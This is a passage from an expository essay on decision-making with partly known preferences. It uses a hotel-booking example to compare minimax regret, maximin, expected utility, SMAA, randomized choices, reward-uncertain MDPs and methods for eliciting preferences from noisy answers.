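| B | 45 | 30 | 45 |
| C | 70 | 0 | 70 |
| D | 0 | 90 | 90 |

The software now books B. Whatever w is, B is at most 45 points worse for her than the best hotel. That is a large possible loss on a 100-point scale, but no other single booking has a lower maximum loss.

Leonard Savage suggested minimax regret without endorsing it, as Regan and Boutilier (2012) note in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*. People often regard it as less conservative than maximin, according to *Robust Active Preference Elicitation* (2020). Regan and Boutilier give a possible reason, which is that minimax regret counts an option as bad for a given candidate utility only if some other option would have done better under that same candidate. Suppose every hotel were an hour from the traveller's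 meeting. If she cared only about closeness, she would be badly off wherever she slept. Maximin would concentrate on that case, but minimax regret would give it little weight because no booking could do much about it.

### Computing maximum regret

With two criteria, the software can find maximum regret by checking both ends of the range of w, because the difference in utility between any two given hotels is a straight line in w and so is highest at one end or the other. With more criteria, each has its own weight, and the software needs linear programming, a standard method for maximising a weighted sum subject to limits on other weighted sums.

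Suppose the software is considering option x and wants to know how much better option y could be. It solves:

maximise Σ wᵢ (yᵢ − xᵢ)

subject to wᵢ ≥ 0 for every criterion i, and Σ wᵢ = 1,

and Σ wᵢ (aᵢ − bᵢ) ≥ 0 for every recorded statement that "a is at least as good as b"

Here xᵢ and yᵢ are the scores on criterion i, and the weights wᵢ are the unknowns. The answer is the pairwise maximum regret of x against y. The software repeats this for every rival y, and MR(x) is the largest answer, or zero if all are negative. It then does the same for every x, so four hotels need 12 small programmes.

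A recorded preference can settle the choice even when it concerns other options. Suppose the software has a record that the traveller prefers A to D. Then 50 ≥ 90 − 80w, so w is at least 0.5. C is the best hotel for every w in this remaining range, so its maximum regret is zero and the software can book it with certainty. As *RIGA* (2023) points out, when the minimax regret is zero, the selected option is necessarily optimal for the decision maker.

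Some problems don't require a linear programme. *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities* (2012) deals with utility functions that add up the values of small groups of features. If the software has only separate lower and upper limits for these values, it can find the worst case by taking the upper limit wherever a value helps y and the lower limit wherever it helps x.

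The calculation becomes hard when there are very many options. In *Constraint-based optimization and utility elicitation using the minimax decision criterion* (Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues, 2006), the options are all the feasible configurations of a product or system. A product with 20 yes-or-no features has up to 1,048,576 configurations, which make about a trillion ordered pairs. That is too many to solve a linear programme for each pair, so researchers search the configurations and the utilities together.

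### Averages and shares of weights

An analyst who is willing to say how probable each w is can use expected utility. A probability distribution over w is called a prior, and the rule is:

expected utility: choose x to maximise ∫ u(x, w) p(w) dw

where p(w) is the prior density. With a uniform prior, every w from 0 to 1 is equally probable. The averages are then 60 for C, 57.5 for B, and 50 for A and D, so the software books C. Utility in the example is linear in w, so only the average w matters, and under the uniform prior this is 0.5.

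Analysts often use a related method when the decision maker has put the criteria in order of importance but has given no numbers. Sarabando and Dias (2009), in *Simple procedures of choice in multicriteria problems without precise information*, describe rank-order centroid weights. With n criteria, the weight of the i-th most important one is:

wᵢ = (1/n) × (1/i + 1/(i + 1) + … + 1/n)

For three criteria, the weights are about 0.61, 0.28 and 0.11. They are the average of all the sets of weights that fit the ranking, so using them has the same effect as a uniform prior over those sets. Sarabando and Dias cite simulations in which these weights led to the truly best option in 79% to 88% of random problems, more often than maximin or minimax regret did. They also say that none of these rules guarantees selecting the option that precise weights would have shown to be best. A hit rate also doesn't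 measure how much value is lost when the selected option isn't the best one.

Lahdelma, Hokkanen and Salminen (1998), in *SMAA*, designed stochastic multicriteria acceptability analysis (SMAA) for groups of decision makers who need not state any preferences. The method takes each option and finds the weights that would make it best, rather than starting from a weight and finding the best option. An option's acceptability index measures the share of possible weights that make it best. Its central weight vector is the typical set of weights among these.

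Hotel D is best when w is below 3/7, C when w is above 5/11, and B when w is between them. If all weights are equally probable, C is best for 54.5% of them, D for 42.9%, B for 2.6% and A for none. The central weights are about 0.73 for C, 0.44 for B and 0.21 for D. With many criteria, these shares are difficult to calculate exactly, so software such as van Valkenhoef's package for the statistical language R estimates them by drawing weights at random.

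B looks like a very poor choice on these figures. *SMAA-2* extends the method to every rank, and this gives a different impression:

| Hotel | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | 20% | 67.5% | 12.5% |
| B | 2.6% | 77.4% | 20% | 0% |
| C | 54.5% | 1.7% | 6.3% | 37.5% |
| D | 42.9% | 0.9% | 6.3% | 50% |

Hotel B is rarely the best, but it ranks first or second for 80% of the weights and never last. C and D are nearly always either very good or very bad.

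SMAA only describes the options. An analyst can show these tables to a group and let the group decide, but a device would need a further rule to choose. The obvious rule is to book the hotel with the largest share, but adding a similar hotel can split that share. Suppose a fifth hotel, E, scores 95 on price and 30 on closeness, much like C. E is now the best option for many of the weights that favoured C, and the shares become 41.4% for D, 33.3% for C and 25.3% for E. The software would now book D, although the two cheap hotels, C and E, together have most of the weights and each has a higher average utility than D.

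### Drawing lots

The software can lower its worst-case expected loss by booking a hotel at random. Let a, b, c and d be the probabilities of booking each hotel. A linear programme finds the best ones:

minimise δ

subject to 40a + 45b + 70c ≤ δ (the expected regret if w = 0),

50a + 30b + 90d ≤ δ (the expected regret if w = 1),

and a + b + c + d = 1, with none of them negative

The device should book B with probability 6/7 and D with probability 1/7. The expected regret is then 38.6 at both ends of the range and lower in between. Its maximum is 6.4 points lower than if the device booked B for certain.

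No lottery can do better. If the opponent chooses w = 0 with probability 4/7 and w = 1 with probability 3/7, B and D both have an expected regret of 38.6, C has 40 and A has 44.3, so every mixture of the four has an expected regret of at least 38.6.

The figure of 38.6 holds only until the software draws. Afterwards the traveller has a room in B, where she may lose up to 45 points, or a room in D, where she may lose up to 90. The average of these two maximum losses, weighted by the lottery's probabilities, is 51.4, which is worse than the 45 for booking B outright. The lottery therefore helps only against an opponent who must choose w without knowing the result. This condition fits the traveller, because her weight doesn't depend on the draw, but she may still be unhappy if she gets the room in D.

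If she made the same trip every week, with the same unknown w, a fresh draw each time would keep her average loss at about 38.6 or less in the long run. For a single trip, the case for the lottery depends on her caring about expected utility, so her utilities must represent how she feels about risk as well as fit the formula for adding up scores. A device that picks at random between options can also sometimes be led through a series of trades that leaves it worse off.

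### Worst case or average?

For a single booking without a lottery, the main choice is between B and C. Under the uniform prior, C is worth 2.5 points more on average, but booking B reduces the largest possible loss from 70 to 45. Somebody booking one room for a stranger might reasonably choose B.

Supporters of averaging object that the largest losses come from extremely rare kinds of people. A traveller with w = 0 would pay any price to be slightly closer to her meeting, and one with w = 1 would stay any distance away to save a dollar. *Modified Polyhedral Method to Elicit Shape-Free Utility and Reduction of Conservatism* (2025) similarly warns that worst-case methods can be excessively conservative when there are many candidate utilities.

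Excluding values of w that nobody believes in can make the guarantee much more useful. If the software's designers know that w lies between 0.2 and 0.8, B's maximum regret falls from 45 to 24, and B is still the minimax regret choice. But the designers then have to defend those limits, and the guarantee doesn't hold for a traveller whose w is outside them.

A more serious objection is that minimax regret can depend on options the software doesn't select. Suppose C turns out to be full. The maximum regret of B is still 45, because it comes from comparing B with D at w = 0. The maximum regret of A falls from 50 to 40, because the 50 came from comparing A with C. The software therefore switches from B to A, although it was never going to book C. Averaging doesn't have this problem, since removing C doesn't change the average utilities of the other hotels, and the software books B. Maximin selects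 A whether or not C is available.

A defender of minimax regret can answer that the switch makes sense. The aim is to limit how much the traveller misses out on, and she misses out on less by staying in A when no very cheap hotel is available. This answer is consistent, but the switch worries me more because someone could influence the list of options.

 The owner of B, for example, would gain by advertising a room like C's and never letting anyone book it.

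The weakness of averaging is that it depends on the prior. In the example, the software books D if the average w is below 3/7, B if it is between 3/7 and 5/11, and C if it is higher. Moving the average from 0.46 to 0.42 changes the booking from C, the cheapest hotel, to D, the closest, and the traveller has confirmed neither figure. If the prior is badly wrong, her loss is limited only by the maximum regret of the booked hotel, which is 70 for C and 90 for D.

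Supporters of averaging reply that a prior can come from evidence. *Distributionally Preference Robust Optimization in Multi-Attribute Decision Making* (2022) treats a person's utility function as random, with each possible function representing a preference she might have on a given occasion. It argues that the past purchases of Hannah, an example shopper, make her average utility a more reasonable guide than the worst case. Those purchases are good evidence about Hannah, but a prior drawn from thousands of other travellers is weaker evidence about this traveller. A company that relies on such a prior may satisfy its customers on average while serving an unusual customer badly every time.

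The same paper proposes a compromise for when the prior is uncertain: choose the option whose lowest average utility across a set of priors is highest. If the designers are confident only that the average w lies between 0.4 and 0.6, the lowest average utilities are 55 for B, 52 for C, 50 for A and 42 for D, so the software books B. The method is ordinary averaging when the set contains a single prior and maximin when it contains every possible prior.

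Averaging therefore seems better for a firm that makes many bookings and can check its prior against what customers later say. For a single booking with no evidence about the person, limiting regret has the advantage of needing only a range for w.

### When the results are uncertain too

The hotels' scores were certain, but a device that invests money has to deal with uncertain results as well as an unknown attitude to risk. The decision maker may have stated that she prefers some lotteries to others, or that she is risk averse, meaning that she would never prefer a gamble to receiving its average payoff for certain. Armbruster and Delage (2015), in *Decision Making Under Uncertainty When Preference Information Is Incomplete*, keep every utility function consistent with such statements and look for the decision that does best under the least favourable of them. They illustrate the method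 by dividing money among investments.

A device can measure what is best in more than one way, and the choice of measure can matter a lot. Suppose it must choose between a certain $40 and an even chance of $0 or $100. The only information it has is that its owner likes money and is risk averse. If every candidate utility function is scaled to give $0 the value 0 and $100 the value 1, the gamble has an expected utility of 0.5 under all of them. The $40 has a utility of at least 0.4, which is its value for a risk-neutral owner. The device therefore takes the gamble if it maximises worst-case expected utility.

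The alternative is to use the certainty equivalent, the certain sum that the decision maker would find exactly as good as the gamble. If she is neutral about risk, this is $50, but if she is extremely averse to it, the sum may be close to $0. In the worst case, the gamble is therefore worth almost nothing, so the device takes the certain $40. If she has said that she prefers the gamble to a certain $30, the gamble's certainty equivalent is at least $30 under every candidate utility, so the device would take the gamble over any smaller certain sum.

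Delage and Li (2015), in *Minimizing risk exposure when the choice of a risk measure is ambiguous*, prove such a guarantee for an investor. Judged by any attitude to risk that fits the investor's statements, the position they select is no riskier than the best certain payoff on offer.

Convex risk measures do not require independence, a disputed axiom of expected utility theory, but they need other assumptions. For example, diversifying must never increase risk, and adding the same certain sum to two positions must not change which is riskier. A person who becomes more willing to take risks as she gets richer would violate the second condition. If only the most basic of these properties are known, the device has to judge each position by its lowest possible payoff, which Delage and Li expect most people to find too conservative.

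### A series of choices

Many devices act repeatedly, and what they do now affects what they can do later. Researchers usually model this with a Markov decision process. At each step the device is in some state and takes an action, which earns a reward and leads, possibly at random, to another state. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. A discount factor makes later rewards count for less.

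Regan and Boutilier assume that the device's designers understand how actions change the state but have only partly specified the rewards. They describe each policy by its visitation frequencies, f, which record how often the device takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted. If r lists the rewards, the value of the policy is r · f, the sum of each reward multiplied by its frequency. Regret then has the same form as before:

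R(f, r) = max over g of r · g − r · f

MR(f) = max over r of R(f, r)

where g is any other policy's visitation frequencies and r is any reward function that fits the specification. If the selected policy has a maximum regret of δ, no other policy can have an expected value more than δ higher, whatever the true rewards are.

A rover can collect samples at two sites and move between them freely. Its designers know that an hour at site X is worth between 2 and 6 points, and an hour at site Y between 3 and 4. With a discount factor of 0.9, a constant reward of 1 point an hour adds up to 10. If the rover always stays at X, it could earn up to (4 − 2) × 10 = 20 points less than the best policy. If it always stays at Y, it could earn up to (6 − 3) × 10 = 30 points less. If it spends 60% of its discounted time at X and the rest at Y, it can fall short by at most 12 points. Under maximin, the rover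 would stay at Y, which guarantees a total of at least 30 points.

Mixing works better here than it did with the hotels because the rover can divide its time, while the traveller could have only one room. The rover's guarantee therefore doesn't disappear after a single draw.

Regan and Boutilier point out that a regret calculation has to keep the same rewards throughout. For maximin, one can work backwards through the steps and find the worst case at each. Doing so for regret would give the imaginary opponent too much power, because he could change the rewards from one step to the next. If he could reset the two sites' values every hour after seeing where the rover was, the mixed policy would seem to risk 24 points instead of 12, and staying at X would look better.

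They therefore alternate between two problems. A linear programme finds the best policy against a short list of opposing rewards and policies. A harder programme then finds the worst case for that policy and adds it to the list. When the list already covers the worst case, the policy is optimal. In tests on random problems, this took few rounds, but each was slow, and the exact method was practical only for small problems. *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs* (2012) gives a faster way to find the policies that are best under at least one reward function, though there may be very many.

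Regan and Boutilier also tested an approximation that was much faster than the exact method, with an average error in minimax regret well under 10%. Because any error understates the worst loss, a designer who reported the approximate figure as a guarantee could be promising too much. To give a guarantee, the designer would need to check the final policy with the exact method.

Some designers need a policy without randomness, perhaps because staff must learn it or a regulator must approve it. This can raise the possible loss, because hedging against several possibilities generally requires a random policy, as *Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes* (2020) notes. The best single policy without randomness can also be hard to find. In *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies*, Lutz, Vos and colleagues (2026) prove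 that finding it is NP-hard for a finite list of possible models that may differ in their rewards and in how actions change the state. This means that no known method solves every large case quickly.

Lutz and colleagues then consider designers who prepare several policies and pick one once they learn the true model, shortly before the device starts. In their example, a rescue team trains for a few possible layouts of a disaster area and chooses a plan after inspecting the site. In all their test problems, adding a second policy reduced regret more than adding any later one, often to nearly zero.

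In the hotel example, if the software could keep both C and D available and learned just before booking which one suited the traveller better, her maximum regret would fall from 45 points to 0.9. A device that never receives this information must still choose a single option, so it cannot offer the guarantee that comes from preparing two.

### Assumptions about the scale, the formula and the options

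All the guarantees for single choices, except those stated in money, compare utilities across different candidates. A loss of 45 points is measured in closeness if w is 0, while a loss of 50 points is measured in price if w is 1. Minimax regret treats these losses as comparable, but the traveller's preferences give no basis for comparing them.

Suppose the designers had scored low price out of 50 instead of 100, so that the four hotels got 25, 35, 50 and 5. With w still running from 0 to 1, the possible rankings of the hotels would be exactly the same. Yet maximin would give B instead of A, minimax regret A instead of B, and the uniform prior D instead of C. This happens because, as Sarabando and Dias warn, a weight has no meaning apart from the range of the scale it multiplies. Only the sets of maximal and potentially optimal hotels would stay the same.

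Designers can reduce this problem by measuring losses in a unit that matters to the decision maker under every candidate utility. Armbruster and Delage use money, in the form of certainty equivalents. Money would not work for a traveller with w = 0, because no discount could make up for a longer walk. The designers would have to rule her out before they could state a limit on losses in dollars.

The guarantees also assume that the formula is right. Ha and Haddawy show that when results are uncertain, a plan with at least as high an expected score as another on every criterion can still be worse overall if the criteria interact. This cannot happen if utility is a weighted sum. Suppose a traveller needs a room and a train seat, and each is useless without the other. One plan gives her a 50% chance of a room alone and a 50% chance of a seat alone. Another gives her a 40% chance of both and a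 60% chance of neither. The first plan scores higher on each criterion, at 50% against 40%, but it is worthless to her because it never provides both.

Finally, the device must know the facts about its options. Huelsman (2024), in *Preference Reasoning Under Partial Alternatives*, studies choices where the preferences are known but some facts about the options are missing, as when somebody selling a used camera leaves out half the details. One option necessarily dominates another if it is better however the gaps are filled, and possibly dominates it if it is better for at least one way of filling them. For some kinds of preference, checking these relations is no harder than comparing complete options, but for others it is much harder. A small gap can undo a guarantee. If B's score for closeness were 35 instead of 45, its maximum regret would be 55, and the software should have booked A.

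## Asking only the questions that matter

So far the software has had to book a room using only what the traveller had already told it. One answer from her before take-off would have removed most of her possible loss. Researchers on preference elicitation assume that she has a true w, which her answers can reveal even if she could never state it numerically. Asking her a question is then an action that takes time and patience, and it is worth taking only if the answer could change the choice.

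Most possible questions are not worth asking. *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* points out that the utility of an impossible outcome has no bearing on a decision. (A POMDP is a model of sequential decisions in which part of the situation is hidden, here the user's utility function.) A decision aid can ignore even relevant information if the burden of obtaining it outweighs the improvement in the decision.

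### One question to the traveller

Suppose the software may ask only one question before she boards, to find out whether w is at least 0.5. She does not need to know what w is, because the software can ask whether she would rather stay in A or D, which tie when w is 0.5.

If she picks A, the software can book C with no regret, as it could earlier when this preference was on record. If she picks D, the minimax regret choice is D, and the worst case is a w of almost 0.5, where C would be 10 points better. The question therefore lowers the smallest maximum regret from 45 to at most 10.

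Averages also improve. Under the uniform prior, the best booking before she answers is C, worth 60 points on average. A yes raises the average w to 0.75, which makes C worth 80. A no lowers it to 0.25, which makes D worth 70. The two answers are equally probable, so asking raises the average from 60 to 75. In general:

value of a query = Σ P(answer) × (average utility of the best option after that answer) − (average utility of the best option now)

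Here the value is 15 points. If w were known exactly, the average would be 75.3, so a single yes or no provides nearly all the benefit of knowing w. Even after a no, knowing w exactly would add only about 0.65 points on average. If answering a question bothers the traveller as much as losing one point, the software should ask only this one.

By contrast, asking whether w is at least 0.95 is worth nothing under the same prior, because the answer would give the software information about the traveller without changing which room it books. It would book C after a yes, and also after a no, when the average w would be 0.475.

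### From a complete model to a few trade-offs

Decision analysts traditionally elicited a whole utility function before comparing any options. Interactive multi-objective programming, which dates from around 1970, alternates between the two tasks. The decision maker looks at a feasible plan and says how much of one objective, such as low cost, she would give up to gain on another. A program uses her answer to find a better plan, and the process repeats until she is satisfied. She only has to judge trade-offs near plans she might adopt.

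*Problem-Focused Incremental Elicitation of Multi-Attribute Utility Models* (Ha and Haddawy 2013, first published in 1997) applies a similar idea to planning under uncertainty. Its program is given how good each plan is on each criterion, but not how much each criterion matters. It first removes every dominated plan. The decision maker then gives the relative weight of two criteria, which lets the program merge them into one. With one fewer criterion, more plans are dominated, and the program removes those too. The decision maker can stop whenever the list is short enough for her.

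Ha and Haddawy's program asks about the two criteria whose rankings disagree most. They compare criteria to jurors who each mark all the competitors. If two jurors rank the competitors in nearly the same order, it hardly matters whose marks count for more. The program measures agreement with the rank correlation coefficient, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones. (Low price and closeness rank the four hotels in opposite orders, so their coefficient is −1.) In random tests, a first question chosen this way eliminated on average 89% as many plans as the best possible first question, compared with 65% for a random pair. The rule can still fail, for example when one of the two criteria has a tiny weight, because the merged ranking will then be almost the same as the other criterion's.

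They also tried the program on a medical problem, how to manage blood clots in the deep veins. It began with 1,022 plans and four criteria: death, a clot in the lungs, bleeding and cost. Removing dominated plans left 91. Setting the relative weight of bleeding and a lung clot reduced these to 25, and weighing the two together against death left 4.

The decision maker never had to trade money directly against the risk of death. But because the four weights had to add up to 1, the answers implied an exchange rate between the two, which a decision maker might well want to see. The program's few questions were also hard to answer. To give the weight of bleeding, the decision maker had to compare a gamble between the best and worst possible outcomes with a guaranteed outcome in which the patient dies with a clot in the lungs and a $50,000 bill but does not bleed.

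### The current choice and its strongest rival

Boutilier and colleagues use minimax regret both to make the recommendation and to decide when to stop. For questions that compare two options, their method works as follows:

1. Find the option with the smallest maximum regret, given the answers so far.
2. If that regret is below a tolerance set in advance, recommend the option and stop.
3. Otherwise, find its strongest rival, the option that would beat it by the most under some candidate utility.
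4. Ask the decision maker which of the two she prefers, discard the candidate utilities that her answer contradicts, and return to the first step.

In the hotel example, the current choice is B. Its strongest rival is D, which beats it by 45 points when w is 0, so B's maximum regret is 45. The software asks the traveller whether she prefers B or D, which score equally when w is 3/7. If she prefers D, D is the best hotel for every remaining w, and the software books it with no regret. If she prefers B, w is at least 3/7, and the software switches to C, which is then at most 1.4 points worse than the best hotel.

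With a tolerance of 5 points, the software can stop after either answer to the comparison of B with D. This comparison works better than A with D, which could leave a regret of 10. The software did not have to search all the possible questions to find it, because the regret calculation had already identified hotels B and D.

If the user prefers the current choice to the rival, that rules out the candidate utility under which the rival looked so much better. That candidate remains possible if the user prefers the rival, so Boutilier and colleagues cannot promise that every answer will reduce the maximum regret. They expect the second answer to help too, because it usually rules out many other candidates.

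They did not test these comparisons. Their experiments instead used questions about whether the value of a small group of features was above a given level. Such a question can take the form of a standard gamble, in which the decision maker chooses between a certain outcome and a lottery between the best and worst outcomes. Wang and Boutilier also study standard gambles that reduce minimax regret with as few questions as possible.

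One strategy in the experiments was to take the value with the widest remaining range and ask about the midpoint of that range. If there are n unknown values, every n questions are guaranteed to at least halve an upper limit on the regret. However, this strategy wastes questions on combinations of features that no available product has. A second strategy was to ask only about values that affected the current choice or its strongest rival. It has no comparable guarantee, but it did much better.

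On a car rental problem with about 62 billion configurations, the second strategy cut the average minimax regret from 18% of the best attainable utility to under 2% after 80 questions, and almost to zero after 160. On a house-buying problem, it cut regret from 40% to under 5% after about 120 questions. Few people would answer 80 questions to rent a car, but Boutilier and colleagues say that they deliberately chose very large problems and that such numbers are reasonable when the stakes are high.

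The full calculation took 83 seconds per question on the car problem, but limiting it to five seconds made the questions hardly any worse. An approximation does less harm in selecting the next question than in a final guarantee, because the program can still calculate the true maximum regret of whatever it recommends.

### Questions chosen by their average benefit

A program that has a prior can ask the question with the highest expected value. *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation* (Chajewska, Koller and Parr, 2000) applies this method to patients considering prenatal diagnosis. The tests can detect a chromosomal abnormality but raise the risk of miscarriage, and the best choice depends heavily on how a woman feels about each outcome. Clinicians often used one utility function for everybody, which led them to recommend testing to all women over 35.

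Chajewska and colleagues start from a probability distribution over utility functions, estimated from earlier patients. Their program finds the strategy with the highest average utility under this distribution. To estimate what the patient would lose if it asked nothing more, the program draws many utility functions at random from the distribution, finds the best strategy for each, and averages how far the recommended strategy falls short of the best one. If this expected loss is below a threshold, the program stops. Otherwise it calculates the value of each possible question, asks the most valuable one, updates the distribution and starts again.

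The program can ask whether a utility is above any of infinitely many levels. Chajewska and colleagues prove that, when the utilities of different outcomes are independent, the best level is always one at which two strategies tie. In the hotel example, C and D tie when w is 0.4375. Asking whether w is above that level raises the average to 75.31, compared with 75 for a level of 0.5, because at any other level some travellers would get C when they preferred D, or the reverse.

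They tested the program on utility functions elicited from 51 pregnant women for an earlier study. Four fifths of the functions supplied the prior, and the program simulated interviews with the women who had given the rest. The model had 108 outcomes. With the looser of two stopping thresholds, the program asked 2.3 to 3.9 questions on average, depending on the mother's age, and the average loss was between 0.01 and 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. With the stricter threshold, it asked 5.9 to 9.0 questions, and the average loss was at most 0.015.

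Some results were worse than the averages suggest. The largest loss was 0.28 with the looser threshold and 0.087 with the stricter one. The regret-based method would keep asking until such losses were impossible, which is one reason it can need more questions. However, the two sets of experiments used different problems, so their totals aren't directly comparable.

Boutilier and colleagues suggest using probabilities to choose the questions and regret to choose the option. A bad prior would then waste some of the decision maker's time, but it would not weaken the guarantee on the final choice.

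Chajewska and colleagues value each question as if it were the last, because planning a whole interview would take too much computing. This can make a program miss questions that are useful only in combination. Suppose a fifth hotel would suit the traveller only if she swims and eats late. Neither answer alone would justify booking it, so the program would ask neither question.

### When to stop

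*Adaptive pairwise preference elicitation for decision support* (Calvo Pascual and Mazurek, 2026) studies when to stop asking how many times better one option is than another. The analytic hierarchy process, a popular method of decision aiding, turns these ratios into a priority for each option. Fifteen options make 105 pairs, but someone who only wants the best option has little use for comparisons among the worst ones.

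The ALEC method begins with enough comparisons to link all the options, directly or through others. It then estimates the priorities and ranks the options. Next, it has the decision maker compare the leader with the highest-ranked option she has not yet compared it with. Once she has compared the leader with every other option, the method moves on to the second-ranked option. It ranks the options again after every answer, so the leader can change.

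In one example with seven drinks, six initial comparisons put water in the lead. ALEC then asks for comparisons of water with tea and water with beer, and both times water is judged three times as good. An upper limit on the probability that water is not the best falls from 35% to 14% and then to 5%. If the program may stop once this limit reaches 10% or less, it needs only 8 of the 21 possible comparisons.

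To calculate this limit, Calvo Pascual and Mazurek assume that the logarithm of each answer equals its true value plus an independent, normally distributed error. The limit is:

β = Σ F( −(xₗ − xⱼ + δ) / (s √Rₗⱼ) ), summed over every rival j of the leader l

Here x is an option's estimated priority on a logarithmic scale, s is the estimated size of the errors, and F is the distribution function of Student's t, a bell curve with thicker tails than the normal distribution. R measures how indirectly the answers connect two options. If only a chain of three comparisons connects them, R is 3. Comparing them directly would reduce R to 3 / (1 + 3) = 0.75, and no other single question would reduce it as much.

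The term δ sets the tolerance, and for a tolerance of 5% it is −log(0.95). Each part of the sum is the probability that one rival is better than the leader by more than δ, so the sum is an upper limit on the probability that at least one rival is. Without a tolerance, the program could keep asking questions for a long time about two nearly equal options, even though either would do.

Calvo Pascual and Mazurek recommend stopping when β is at most 10% or when the number of additional comparisons reaches twice the number of options. They simulated this rule with 11 and 15 options and three levels of error, running each combination 1,000 times. With a 5% tolerance, the rule saved 11% to 36% of the additional comparisons the cap allowed. It used an average of 14 out of 22 for 11 options and small errors, and 26.6 out of 30 for 15 options and large errors.

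The limit on β stopped between 28% and 70% of the runs, and the rest continued to the cap. Among those that stopped early, at most 9.5% exceeded the tolerance, against a nominal 10%. The 9.5% comes from runs with 15 options and large errors, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 6.6% to 13.5%, so the true rate could exceed 10%. When Calvo Pascual and Mazurek gave the program a more optimistic prior about the size of the errors, the rate rose to between 17% and 18% in the noisiest cases. Keeping the rate within 10% therefore depends on a good guess about how erratic the decision maker is.

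They also derive a guarantee that requires no probabilities, but its conditions are hard to meet. With 11 options, for example, a leader that beats every other option by nine to one qualifies only if the inconsistency in the full set of answers is no more than about a third of what analysts usually accept. In the simulations with 11 or 15 options, the guarantee almost never applied, although a leader that had won all its comparisons usually also won on the full set of answers.

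A simulated decision maker has a true best option and makes independent errors. A real person can get tired, stick too closely to an earlier figure, or answer differently when the questions come in another order. ALEC also shows the user the same leading option repeatedly, which might make them attached to it or bored with it. Because ALEC concentrates on the leader's closest rivals, the comparisons it skips may be mostly easy ones, and 20% fewer questions would then save less than 20% of the effort. Calvo Pascual and Mazurek did not measure effort, and they call for an experiment with real users as the main next step.

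### When an answer is wrong

Suppose the traveller's w is 0.3. Hotel D is worth 66 points to her and A is worth 50, but she misreads the question and says she prefers A. The software concludes that w is at least 0.5 and books C, which is worth 44 to her. She loses 22 points compared with D, but the software calculates a maximum regret of zero.

The traveller's later answers cannot reveal the mistake. Boutilier and colleagues assume that people answer correctly, and their strategies never ask a question whose answer already follows from earlier ones. This saves time, but it also means the traveller cannot contradict herself. If she were asked such redundant questions, she might, and then no candidate utility would fit all her answers. Ha and Haddawy note that a program can detect such a contradiction, but they leave open how to find the faulty statement.

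Not every mistake matters this much. Chajewska and colleagues point out that people answer least reliably when two options are almost equally good to them. An error does little harm when the options being considered for booking are nearly tied. If w were 0.43, a wrong answer would again lead to C, but the traveller would lose only about 1.4 points. The serious errors come from people who have a clear preference but misunderstand the question.

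With a noise model, the software treats an answer as evidence instead of proof. Suppose the traveller answers wrongly 10% of the time. After a yes, w still has a 10% probability of being below 0.5, and the average utility of C is 76 instead of 80. After a no, the average utility of D is 66 instead of 70. The value of the question falls from 15 points to 11. If she were wrong more than about 41% of the time, the software should book C whatever she said, so asking would be pointless.

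Under such a model, asking about the same thing twice can be useful. If the errors in her answers are independent, two yeses leave only about a 1.2% chance that w is below 0.5. But if she misread the description of hotel A both times, the second yes adds no information.

Noise models keep the true w among the candidates, so later answers can correct an earlier mistake. But they can't restore the guarantee of zero regret. Because w = 0 is still possible after a yes, the maximum regret of C is 70 again, and the software can only report that such a loss is improbable.

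Escamocher, Pourkhajouei and colleagues (2024), in *Interactive Preference Elicitation under Noisy Preference Models*, argue that updating probabilities requires a prior and is often too slow for a live conversation. Their program instead takes a large random sample of possible sets of weights and counts how many of the answers would be mistakes if each set were the true one. It keeps the sets with the fewest mistakes, or within a small margin of the fewest, and looks for an option that is best under all of them.

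Suppose the traveller with w = 0.3 wrongly prefers A to D, but then correctly prefers D to C and D to B. If the software treated all three answers as certain, no w would remain. Counting mistakes gives this instead:

| Possible w | Answers that would be mistakes |
|---|---|
| Below 3/7 | 1 |
| Between 3/7 and 0.4375 | 2 |
| Between 0.4375 and 0.5 | 3 |
| Above 0.5 | 2 |

The software keeps only the values below 3/7 and books D, the right hotel. It can do this only because it kept asking questions after her first answer. A program that treated her first answer as certain would have stopped there, because its maximum regret would already have been zero.

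Escamocher and colleagues also calculate how many more of the decision maker's answers a false candidate contradicts than the true one does. If the two candidates disagree on K questions and the decision maker makes independent mistakes at a rate ρ, the difference averages K(1 − 2ρ). With ten such questions and an error rate of 10%, the average is 8, with a standard deviation of 1.9. With only two such questions, a single wrong answer would leave the candidates level, so the shortest possible interview gives little protection against mistakes. The formula assumes the same error rate for easy and hard questions, so it may overstate how often people go wrong on the easy ones.

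### Questions before departure

A device cannot use any of these methods once it is working alone, but its designers can use them beforehand. They have to choose questions without knowing exactly which decision the device will face. While the traveller is in the air, her software might find rooms in all four hotels or in only two.

The designers can calculate a question's value for each list of hotels and then take an average. Suppose there is a 50% chance that all four have rooms, a 30% chance that only D is full, and a 20% chance that only A and B are left. With the uniform prior and answers that are always correct, two possible questions compare as follows:

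| Hotels with rooms | Chance | Value of asking if w is at least 0.5 | Value of asking if w is at least 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C and D | 50% | 15 | 10.8 |
| A, B and C | 30% | 5.6 | 4.4 |
| A and B | 20% | 0 | 0.5 |
| Average | | 9.2 | 6.8 |

If only A and B are left, asking about 0.5 is useless because the software would book B after either answer. Asking about 0.5 is still the better choice before the flight, because it helps more in the more likely cases. The software should store the answer as well as the name of a hotel, because the same limit on w can settle a choice among hotels that nobody had listed.

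An interview before departure can also end early. Ha and Haddawy want a program to ask for the most useful information first, so that the decision maker can stop at any time and get a reasonable recommendation. If the airline calls the traveller to board after one question, that question should have been the one worth 9.2 points.

Wrong answers deserve more attention here than on a website, because the traveller cannot object before the software books. Before she leaves, the software could therefore tell her that it will book C if both C and D have rooms, and ask whether she wants that. Once she has said that she prefers A to D, this question would have no value in a regret calculation, because C already has no possible regret. But if she misread the first question, asking this one would give her a chance to avoid losing 22 points.

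## Choosing when there is no preference to find

The question-asking methods all assume that the traveller has a true w. If she has no view on how to trade price against closeness, no question will uncover one. Robert Aumann, Amartya Sen and Truman Bewley worked out how to choose in that case. Roughly, any maximal option is permissible, so the software may book any hotel that no single other hotel beats under every candidate utility.

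John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, whose axioms underlie modern expected utility theory, had already allowed for such gaps. In a passage that Sauro quotes, they grant that a person may be unable to say whether she prefers one option, prefers the other, or finds them equally desirable. They thought it was a question of fact how often this happens.

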